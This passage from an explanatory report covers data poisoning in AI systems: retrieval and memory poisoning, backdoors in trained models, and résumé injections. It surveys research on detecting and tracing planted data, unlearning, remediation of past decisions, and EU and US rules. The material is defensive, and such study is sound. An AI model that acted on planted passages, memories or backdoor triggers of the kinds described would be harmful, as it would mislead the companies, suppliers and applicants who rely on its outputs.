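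Without an attack, a system using the method answered 71% of one set of questions about current events correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the planted text said. Their tests mostly allowed one planted passage among ten. The method also reduced the success rate of known attacks from over 90% to about 10%. Its main drawback is the extra computing it needs, because the model has to answer once for each group.

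*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids these repeated answers by comparing combinations of passages before the model reads them. It looks for the combination most similar to the majority of the others, which works only if most combinations contain no planted passage. Ten passages form 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two passages are planted, but only 21, less than half, if three are. With 20% of the retrieved passages planted, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and the system answered 71% of questions correctly.

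Both methods need the useful genuine passages to outnumber the planted ones. Five forged messages about a supplier's new bank account would win the vote if the company had only two genuine messages about the supplier's account. A vote can also reject true information. When a supplier really changes banks, its first message about the new account contradicts all the older ones, so the system will probably keep using the old number. For bank details that is the safer mistake, provided someone then calls the supplier. But the newest price list or safety notice is often the one that matters.

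### When does human review add protection?

Many companies rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In one survey cited by the University of Washington, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review.

In 2025, the university's researchers tested how well such review works. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Each time, participants chose three of five candidates. Four were equally qualified, two of them white and two of another race, and the fifth was unqualified. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants did too, and they followed it about 90% of the time even when it was severely biased. In their paper on the experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson,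 Sim and colleagues (2025) add that recommendations could influence even people who thought them poor.

If recruiters were equally reluctant to overrule manipulated recommendations, review would stop about four out of 40, but the experiment can't establish that figure. Its participants were recruited online and weren't choosing real colleagues. The four main candidates were also equally good, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one. A recruiter might well object if an injection put someone clearly unqualified at the top. The experiment is a closer match for decisions near the cut-off, where candidates are similar and manipulation helps most.

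Training reduced bias modestly, by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, so asking people to confirm every case can make review worse.

Review adds the most when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. A clerk can get new evidence by calling the supplier, but reading only the model's explanation may mean reading the attacker's version of events. Roy and colleagues argue that reviewers also need the original documents, a specific thing to check and the authority to change the result. Asking a reviewer "Is there proof of this licence?" is better than asking "Do you agree with this recommendation?"

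The order of work probably matters as well. Participants showed little bias when they saw no recommendation, so an employer could have recruiters record their own judgment of borderline candidates before they see the model's recommendation. This takes longer, but the employer can then investigate every case where the two differ.

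## How is bad data traced, and how is its effect undone?

An investigation usually starts with one decision that looks wrong, such as a payment that the real supplier never received. Suppose the software paid the invoice with the new bank account because the invoice scored 0.69, when it should have scored 0.75 and gone to a clerk. Two different faults could each have lowered z to 0.8, which gives that score. Poisoned training records may have lowered the weight on a changed account from 1.8 to 1.5, or the register feed may have given the supplier's age as six years instead of three. Someone who has only the score can't tell which fault occurred, but someone who also has the stored inputs and weights can find out in a minute.

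### What the log has to contain

| Stored with each decision | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The input values the model received | Did a feed or lookup supply a wrong value? |
| The model version and a list of its training data | Did retraining change the score? |
| The retrieved documents or context rows | What evidence did the model read? |
| The source and author of each of these | What else came from the same place? |
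| The version of the master file and allow lists | Did someone edit an entry beforehand? |
| The threshold and rules in force | Did the cut-off change instead of the score? |
| The score, the final action and any override | Did the software or a person decide? |

An engineer can use these records to replay the decision, first without changes, to check that the stored data reproduce the original score. If they don't, the log is incomplete or the model's output varies randomly. The engineer then replaces one part at a time with a verified or earlier version. If last month's weights return the invoice's score to 0.75, the cause is in the training data. If both faults are present, the invoice scores 0.62, and correcting either one alone raises the score only to 0.69. The software would still pay the invoice at that score, so the engineer should also test corrections in combination.

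Alparslan points out that when people keep editing a table, someone can delete a planted row after it has affected a prediction, and nobody can then reproduce that prediction from the query row and the output alone. A nightly snapshot would miss a row that existed only from 10:00 to 10:05. Copying the whole context for every prediction would record it, but with 2,000 context rows and 10,000 invoices a month, that means storing 20 million rows a month.

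A change log takes less space. The company keeps one copy of the table and records every later addition, edit and deletion with its time and author. To see the table as it stood at 10:01, an engineer starts from the copy and applies the changes up to that minute. If the software draws a random sample of rows for each prediction, it also has to store the row numbers in each sample. People who can edit the table should not be able to edit the log.

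### Tracing a score to training records

With a small model, the simplest method is to leave out the records from one supplier, clerk or week, for example, then retrain the model and rescore the suspicious case. If one weekly batch from the past year caused the drop, an engineer can find it with about six retrainings by repeatedly halving the range of weeks.

Leaving out one record at a time rarely identifies the bad data. If 50 planted records together lowered a weight by 0.3, each accounts for about 0.006, which moves the invoice's score by roughly 0.001. There are also far too many combinations of records to test them all.

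Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a record without any retraining:

change in error on case x ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(r)

Here r is the record, n is the number of training records, and ∇L is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would most increase the error on a case. H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average training error curves around the fitted parameters. The invoice formula has four parameters, so H has 16 entries. The calculation becomes slow and unreliable for a large neural network with millions of parameters.

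Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, tried influence functions on an image classifier with a backdoor. Precision and recall both stayed below 69%. On a larger image collection, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. They therefore designed a method that rules out innocent groups of records instead of looking for guilty ones:

1. For each training record, calculate how the model's last layer would change if the model were to unlearn that record.
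2. Use a clustering algorithm to divide the records into two groups with similar effects.
3. Briefly train a copy of the model to forget one group while keeping what it learned from the rest.
4. If the copy still gives the wrong answer with at least the same confidence, set that group aside as innocent.
5. Repeat with the remaining records until no group can be split or set aside.

The test in the fourth step is

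ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

F is the original model, F⁻ is the copy, x is the misclassified case and y is the wrong answer. The loss ℓ is lower when a model is more confident in y.

Across nine tests with six kinds of attack, at least 98.4% of the records the method identified were planted (precision), and it found at least 96.8% of all the planted records (recall). The test closest to business data used a malware detector trained on 600,000 records with 2,351 inputs each. In that test, precision was 99.2%, recall was 98.2%, and the trace took 58 minutes. The slowest test, on 2.6 million face images, took about three and a half hours. Four countermeasures against the method lowered precision and recall by less than 4%.

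Even at these rates, the method flags some clean records. In one test, an attacker planted about 5,000 of 50,000 images. With 98.9% recall and 99.5% precision, the method would find about 4,945 of them and wrongly flag about 25 others. If the flagged records came from customers, the company should check each one before blaming anyone.

The method also needs the full training data and access to the model's parameters, so a company that rents a model can't use it. In the backdoor tests with false labels, planted records made up 10% of the training data by default, probably far more than an invoice fraudster could supply. The method identifies records, but only their provenance can connect them to a supplier, a clerk or a breached server.

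### Tracing an answer to a document or memory

When a language model answers from retrieved documents, the search is much smaller, because only documents that rank highly for the question could have affected the answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, a method that starts from a question and a wrong answer reported by a user. It takes the documents in order of similarity to the question, five at a time, and has the model answer from each group alone. It stops once half the groups tested do not produce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen candidate documents.

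The method then gives each candidate three scores: how similar it is to the question, how well a language model can predict the question from it, and how well the model can predict the wrong answer from it. The method puts these scores on a common scale and averages them, and a clustering algorithm then divides the candidates into "planted" and "genuine".

This method correctly classified 97% to 100% of the candidate texts on two question sets and nine attacks. Deleting the texts it identified reduced the attack success rate, which had ranged from 69% to 100%, to at most 1% on all five question sets tested. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight powerful graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent in model fees.

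An earlier tool, RAGForensics, uses a language model to identify planted texts. It did well on attacks that inserted a false answer. But on the same two question sets, it missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts in attacks designed to make the system refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues think instructions in those texts misled the model.

RAGOrigin always divides its candidates into two groups, so it can flag some as suspect even when none were planted. An investigator has to establish separately that poisoning caused the error, because the model may have been wrong on its own or a genuine document may have been out of date.

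Memories can be traced by replay. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, remove one retrieved memory at a time and repeat the event:

influence of memory m = harm with m − harm without m

They combine this with a second score for memories that contradict similar entries, then delete the highest-ranked ones. On GPT-4o, this reduced attack success from 70% to 0% in a question-answering test and from 83% to 0% in a test with a reasoning agent. Deleting the same number of memories at random made almost no difference. On a DeepSeek model, 10% of the attacks on question answering still worked. Between 15% and 20% of the stored memories were planted, so the tests don't show how well the method finds a single bad entry among thousands.

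Removing one item at a time can fail when several planted items support the same answer. In Alparslan's experiment on tables, two copied rows flipped nearly as many of TabPFN's predictions as three did. If an investigator removes only one of three copies, the wrong prediction will usually remain, so each copy may appear harmless when tested this way. Removing identical or very similar rows together avoids this problem. Replay also takes time. *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that an agent that retrieved ten memories needs ten replays, each repeating the agent's actions.

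### What each remedy leaves behind

| Remedy | What it corrects | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a document, row or memory | Later answers that would have used it | Summaries and memories derived from it |
| Restore an earlier model | The effect of more recent training data | The bad records, which return at the next retraining |
| Retrain without the bad records | All direct influence of those records | The influence of bad records nobody found |
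| Remove influence without full retraining | Some of the effect, at lower cost | Targeted errors and backdoors |

Deleting bad data is quick, but software may have copied the content elsewhere. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems for AI agents by having an agent read one planted text and then continue with other tasks. Of the later sessions that retrieved any planted content, 18% to 40%, depending on the system, retrieved entries derived from the original poisoned entry, either alone or with the original. This rose to between 37% and 63% when a language model had refined the planted text to make it more effective.

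The researchers did not test deletion, but these entries would presumably survive if someone deleted only the original. Searching for the original wording may miss them, because some systems store a rewritten version. Each memory entry therefore needs a record of the entries it came from, so that the company can find and delete the original and everything derived from it.

Restoring an earlier model is almost as quick if the company has kept one, but choosing the right version can be difficult. Suppose three retrainings each lowered the weight on a changed account by 0.1. Going back one version raises the weight from 1.5 to 1.6 and the invoice's score from 0.69 to 0.71, so the software holds the invoice again. This resolves the complaint but leaves two thirds of the damage. The older model also lacks anything useful that the later ones learned, such as how to recognize a new type of fraud.

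If models have adapted to a faulty feed, a list of the training data for each model version helps the company find them. When the company repairs the feed, it also has to retrain those models or restore versions from before the fault at the same time.

Retraining from scratch removes the direct influence of every record the company leaves out, but the company has to find those records first. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any planted records left in the data will put the backdoor in the new model too. If an attacker planted 1,000 records among 100,000 and the company finds 800, the other 200 still make up 0.2% of the data. In Kaspersky's test on its own mail filter, 0.1% was enough to create a backdoor. Unity had to rebuild its training data before retraining, which was one reason it expected its recovery to take months.

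A company that divides its data among several models and combines their predictions by vote needs to retrain only the models that received bad records. But 40 bad records spread at random over 100 models would affect about 33 of them.

### Can a model forget without full retraining?

Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen records by adjusting the trained model. Researchers developed many of them so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods under generous conditions. Each method received a complete list of the planted records and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. None matched full retraining, and none worked against every type of attack.

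In one test, 750 planted images lowered a classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% from full retraining. But the same method usually failed against attacks aimed at particular images, even when overall accuracy was good. A company that checked only accuracy might therefore wrongly conclude that it had repaired the model. A standard test for traces of deleted data also missed influence from the planted images that a more sensitive test detected.

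The researchers suggest two reasons. Planted records move the model's parameters further than ordinary records do, so undoing the change takes more training than the methods allow. They also move the parameters in directions that clean records hardly affect, so more training on clean data doesn't reverse the change. Experiments on simpler models supported both explanations. Shan and colleagues' method also makes the model unlearn groups of records, but it needs only a rough comparison of two models and doesn't deploy the altered one.

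More recent results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting, even when the model's owner had identified the planted data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods get worse rapidly when the owner knows less than 80% of the manipulated records. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) removed the effect of contaminated records from small models on an artificial dataset, but fully retraining models that size usually takes little compute.

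One newer method works even if the original training data no longer exist. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, collect a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption and train a copy of the model on them, which makes the problem worse. They then move the original model in the opposite direction:

corrected parameters = θ − α(θ′ − θ)

θ stands for the original parameters, θ′ for those of the copy, and α for the size of the correction. On image classifiers, this almost eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but recovered only part of the accuracy lost to random wrong labels. To build the examples, the company has to know what the backdoor's marker looks like.

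### Correcting past decisions

Repairing the model doesn't change past decisions, so the company first has to find every decision that used the faulty component. These are all the cases that had a planted document in the model's context, or everything a bad model scored between its release and its replacement.

The company can then rescore these cases with the repaired system, using corrected inputs and the threshold in force at the time. Suppose a bad model scored 5,000 invoices in two weeks. Rescoring may change many scores slightly but move perhaps only 60 invoices across the threshold. Of these, 45 were paid and should have gone to a clerk, while 15 were held unnecessarily. Staff can start with the 45 by calling the suppliers on numbers already on file. If a language model produces the scores, the company should again average several runs per invoice.

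Rescoring identifies decisions that would have been different, which are not always the ones that were wrong. Some of the 45 suppliers did change banks, and a forged invoice may still score 0.65 on the repaired model. An applicant whose corrected score passes the cut-off may deserve another review, but the job may already have gone to someone else.

The company also needs to correct scores and records it has passed to others. Equifax, for example, could not rerun the scoring models of customers that had bought its miscalculated attributes. A company in that position needs a list of who received each value and when. Its correction should identify the old value so that recipients can find the decisions and training records that used it.

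Wrong labels may be the easiest part of the cleanup to forget. Suppose the company paid 200 forged invoices because of the bad model, and the real suppliers complained about 80. The other 120 would enter the training data as "not fraud". Even if the company deletes every record the attacker planted, those 120 false labels remain, and the next model will be trained on them. Changing all labels from the affected period to "fraud" would be just as wrong, since most of the invoices were honest. It is safer to mark the labels from that period as unknown and keep those invoices out of training until someone has verified them.

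If clerks saw the faulty score, their decisions from the same period also need checking, as do any suppliers they added to the allow list because of it. The company should check these before it retrains the model, and should move the bad records to a separate archive instead of destroying them. Engineers can then use the records to test the next model, and investigators can compare them with any second batch found later.

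## Who is responsible for the data, and what do law and standards require?

To undo the effect of bad data, a company needs logs, training records and earlier versions of the model. If the company bought the software, the vendor holds some of these and may depend on data from suppliers the customer has never heard of.

### Who controls what?

Suppose the invoice feature comes from a vendor that trains one model on the records of 500 customers. Four parties then influence each score:

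| Party | What it controls | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Training data, weights, release dates | Whether a customer's labels and master file are correct |
| Customer | Its clerks' labels, the master file, the threshold, the allow list | Other customers' records, and why a weight changed |
| Data supplier | The supplier ages from the company register | Which models use the ages, and for what |
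| Sender of the invoice | The text, amount and account number | The score and the threshold |

The parties also depend on each other's care. At Unity, bad data from one large customer damaged a model that served other advertisers too.

Real chains can be much longer. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes software built on a general-purpose model that is hosted by a cloud company and tuned on someone else's data. The software may also retrieve documents from a constantly changing collection. If it calls a search engine while it runs, the search company may not know that its results feed into a hiring decision. Suppliers often know about coming updates or new risks before the software company does, but only the software company knows how all the parts interact.

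### When the vendor changes the model

A vendor can replace a model overnight, and the customer may notice only that different invoices are held. Even if the vendor tested the new model properly, it may work worse for some customers. Suppose it catches 82% of forged invoices across 500 equally large customers, up from 80%. One customer's rate could still have fallen from 80% to 60%, because that drop would lower the overall figure by only 0.04 percentage points. The vendor's claim of an improvement would be true overall but wouldn't apply to that customer.

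The customer also chose its threshold for the old model. If the new model scores the same invoices 0.06 lower, the invoice that scored 0.75 now scores 0.69, which is below the threshold, so the software pays it.

Five contract terms would help, although each has limits:

| Term | What the customer could ask for | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | A version number and 30 days' notice, with the old version still available | Impractical if the vendor retrains every night |
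| Data sources | A list of sources, who writes the labels, and whether the vendor pools customers' records | The vendor may regard this as a trade secret |
| Logs | The inputs, model version and retrieved documents for each decision | Privacy law may limit how long the customer can keep them |
| Test access | A way to score its own cases on a new version before release | Reveals only changes that affect those cases |
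| Incident reports | The dates of any fault, with the wrong and corrected values | Covers only faults that the vendor discovers |

A vendor that retrains its model every night could decide when to notify a customer based on how retraining affects that customer's scores. Each night, it would rescore a fixed set of the customer's verified cases and report any whose scores crossed the threshold.

Test access is probably the most useful of the five terms, because the vendor can grant it without revealing its data or weights. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get any of them. It can still send verified cases through the live feature every day, if the vendor's terms of use allow it, but it will discover a change only after release.

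### Owners, permissions and the power to stop a feed

Each feed needs a named owner inside the company who knows what the values mean, reads the alerts and hears from the supplier before a format changes. Vanderbilt, where someone read the reports daily, caught its laboratory faults at once, while HMRC did not notice a change in its flight data until the rollout. Two cases don't prove that ownership made the difference, but naming an owner is an easy precaution.

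The owner can then settle who may write what. For the invoice feature, the permissions might look like this:

| Data | Who can change it | Who has to approve | Who has no write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud labels | The clerk assigned to the case | A second clerk, if the bank account has changed | The buyer who chose the supplier |
| Supplier master file | Accounts staff | A colleague who has called the supplier | The supplier |
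| Allow list | Reviewers | A supervisor | The clerk who handled the invoice |
| Register feed | The data supplier, in an agreed format | The feed's owner, if a format or meaning changes | Everyone else |

People who label cases shouldn't benefit from the labels. This rules out a fraudster's accomplice and a clerk whose bonus depends on how few invoices the company puts on hold. Having a second clerk approve each label helps most if the software picks that clerk at random. Suppose two of 20 clerks are working together. When one enters a false label, the chance that the other is picked to approve it is 1 in 19. The chance of getting three false labels approved in a row is about 1 in 7,000, assuming that honest clerks look at what they approve. Alparslan's attack on tabular foundation models worked far more reliably with three copied rows than with one, so a second clerk would make it much harder.

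Before the company accepts a new data source, the source's owner should find out who writes the data, whether they gain from the result, and what unit each column uses. The software can then score cases with and without the new source for a few weeks, while the company uses only the scores without it. Once the source is in use, each record should carry its provenance, meaning where it came from, who supplied or changed it, and when.

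Somebody also needs the power to stop ingestion at once, without asking the department that wants the data. The company should decide in advance what the software does while ingestion is stopped. Yesterday's supplier ages are wrong by at most a day, so the software can keep using them. If someone has tampered with the master file, the software should go back to the last verified copy and hold any invoice that doesn't match. Sending every invoice to the clerks is rarely realistic. At 10,000 invoices a month and 20 working days, they would get 500 a day instead of the usual 25, and would soon want the feed restarted even if it hadn't been repaired.

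### The 2025 guidance on AI data security

Many of these measures also appear in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It isn't binding, and in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encourages these organisations to review it.

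The agencies recommend checking data for malicious or inaccurate material before ingesting it and digitally signing each dataset on arrival. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision, and a provenance database should record every change in a log that nobody can rewrite. Before each training run, the software should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the company should stop the training and audit the whole database. New data and user feedback need the same security as the original training data, and the company should revalidate the model each time it adds either.

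Some attacks the agencies want to prevent are cheap. Some public image collections are lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses have expired. Someone who buys the expired addresses can replace the images, and for one collection this costs as little as 60 dollars. If the list includes a hash of each original image, anyone who downloads a replacement can detect the swap.

But a signature shows only who supplied a record and that nobody has altered it since. If a dishonest clerk labels a forged invoice "not fraud", the false label still has a valid signature. The agencies also suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of "known" compromised data, but a supplier can truthfully certify this without ever having checked.

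Their advice on telling drift from an attack is weaker. They consider slow changes more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. Yet one of their own examples of drift, a column that switches from miles to kilometres, is abrupt. The Equifax error was abrupt too, and gradual poisoning can pass for drift. A company that followed this rule could mistake a broken feed for an attack, or retrain its model on records that an attacker planted.

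None of the guidance's sections on risk covers instructions hidden in documents that a language model reads.

### The EU AI Act: dates and scope

The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for "high-risk" systems, but as of December 2026 they don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The listed uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review, so the rules would cover software that ranks job applicants, but probably not a feature that checks suppliers' invoices.

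The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed it in July with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose recitals cite delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Vendors have a strong reason to wait for the standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU has officially published them, a vendor that follows them will be presumed to comply with the law.

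The Act divides the duties mainly between the "provider", usually the vendor, and the "deployer", usually the customer.

### Articles 10 and 15: the vendor's duties

Article 10 covers data used for training, validation and testing. The provider's data management has to cover where the data came from and how people labelled, cleaned and updated them. The provider also has to state its assumptions about what the data measure and look for gaps and harmful biases. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

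Article 10 doesn't mention data that a model reads when it makes a prediction, which matters for tabular foundation models and retrieval. If a bank trains a credit model on 2,000 past loans, those loans are training data. If it puts the same loans into the context of a tabular foundation model, they influence each decision at least as much but may no longer fall under Article 10. Regulators could interpret "training data" more broadly.

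Article 15 comes closer to the subject of planted and faulty data. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists these duties:

- High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in the environment where they operate.
- If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.
- The system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities.
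- Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to cause a mistake.

The first duty applies even without an attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, which can change the format of the images the model receives.

The third duty may not cover people who are allowed to submit data. A loan officer who adds a fictitious customer to the table of past loans has permission to write there, and an applicant who invents a job has permission to send a résumé. Neither is obviously an unauthorised third party, so the vendor's duty may rest on the more general wording about errors and deceptive inputs. Article 15 also sets no minimum accuracy or maximum attack success rate, and leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed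 to encourage.

### Articles 25 and 26: the customer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the customer, called the deployer. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure they are "relevant and sufficiently representative". This wording doesn't require the data to be correct, although under Article 10, training data should have as few errors as possible. The deployer must also monitor the system, report serious incidents immediately, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

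It must keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A lender that deletes them after six months will have no logs to examine when borrowers default a year later, so the minimum is too short for credit decisions.

Under Article 25, a customer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. An employer that starts to rank applicants with a general-purpose assistant would probably take on a provider's duties. The assistant's original provider then has to disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if that provider clearly stated that its system must not become a high-risk one, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The employer could then have all the duties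 of a provider with much less information about the system.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. Most free and open-source components are exempt. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

Schnurr considers it unworkable to require an agreement with every supplier in a long chain, because the provider may not know who they all are. He proposes that each company obtain information from its direct suppliers, who would get it from theirs. He would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out use in such systems. This would simplify compliance, but a search engine or public website that a model uses while it runs would have no such duty to the provider. The paper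 received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, and such limits would suit large suppliers.

Providers also need a plan for monitoring their systems after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. That could leave providers only three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

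### US guidance for banks

Until April 2026, the main US guidance on models in banks was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators then replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is mainly for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

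The regulators describe testing that includes critically assessing the quality and relevance of incoming data, and monitoring that accounts for changes in clients, products and markets. They also want banks to consider what happens when several models rely on the same data. For example, a bank that used Equifax's attributes for both loan approvals and credit limits would have had two faulty models at once in March 2022.

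The regulators acknowledge that a vendor may not share its code, data or methods, but they say the bank should still validate the product and compare its outputs with real outcomes. They also warn about conflicts of interest between the people who develop a model and those who validate it. Clerks who benefit from the labels they assign raise a similar concern.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call new and rapidly evolving, and lets each bank choose its controls for them. The regulators plan to ask for information on both, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. If a bank used the invoice feature, the guidance would cover the fraud score but not a language model that reads the supplier's letter and adjusts that score. The guidance does not mention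 deliberate poisoning.

### NIST's unfinished work

The US standards institute NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. In January 2026, it published an outline for predictive AI (NIST, 2026) that includes an example close to the résumé cases. A model scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the first screening, and the employer updates it after interviews and hires. Like a lender's model, it would get no outcome data for the people it rejected.

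The proposed controls include minimum access rights, limits on who can make changes, provenance, fail-safe procedures, and accepting input only from trusted sources in approved formats. The last control suits a feed from a company register. An employer can't restrict résumés to trusted sources, since most applicants are strangers, but it could restrict the format. An online form with plain text fields prevents applicants from hiding white text on a white background, though they can still list a job they never had.

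The outline is not binding. NIST planned to release a full draft by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June. But *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST's project page, still listed the January outline as the latest document when it was last updated on 20 October. The project was renamed after a September executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A separate volume will cover generative AI.

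NIST also has a broader draft, the Cyber AI Profile, from December 2025. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) notes that it is voluntary for most organisations and contains recommended considerations rather than requirements.

In a third project, NIST plans to update its guidance on incident response after a workshop with more than 400 participants, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants stressed that responders need to see into deployed systems, know which vendor is responsible for what, and have usable evidence. A company without a contractual right to logs or incident reports will lack much of this during an incident.

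### Can documentation replace testing?

It is too early to judge most of these rules by their results. The EU's high-risk requirements have no compliance record because they don't apply yet, and the US bank guidance won't produce one through enforcement. The NSA and its partners give figures for the cost of some attacks but not for how much the measures they recommend help. But the penalty against Equifax shows that regulators don't always need a law on AI to act.

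Since most of the rules call for records of some kind, a vendor might argue that good documentation makes testing by the customer unnecessary. The argument has some merit, because a test covers only the cases someone thought to include. A list of data sources might show that suppliers' own reports become "not fraud" labels, which a customer could hardly discover from scores. The vendor can also write one document for all 500 customers.

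Documentation records what people knew when they wrote it, and the damage usually comes from something they didn't know. Even a perfect description of the training data won't help if a feed starts sending ages in months the next morning. Knowing about a problem isn't enough either. HMRC knew the limits of its flight data and still postponed the check that would have caught many of the errors. The Federal Reserve and its partners treat testing as a core part of developing a model, while documentation helps with continuity, tracking and repairs.

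Documentation is most useful for deciding what to test. Suppose the vendor's list shows that every undisputed payment is labeled "not fraud". The customer could then ask the vendor to retrain a test copy of the model on data that also includes 50 small, undisputed payments to a new account, and check whether a large forged invoice for that account still scores above 0.70.
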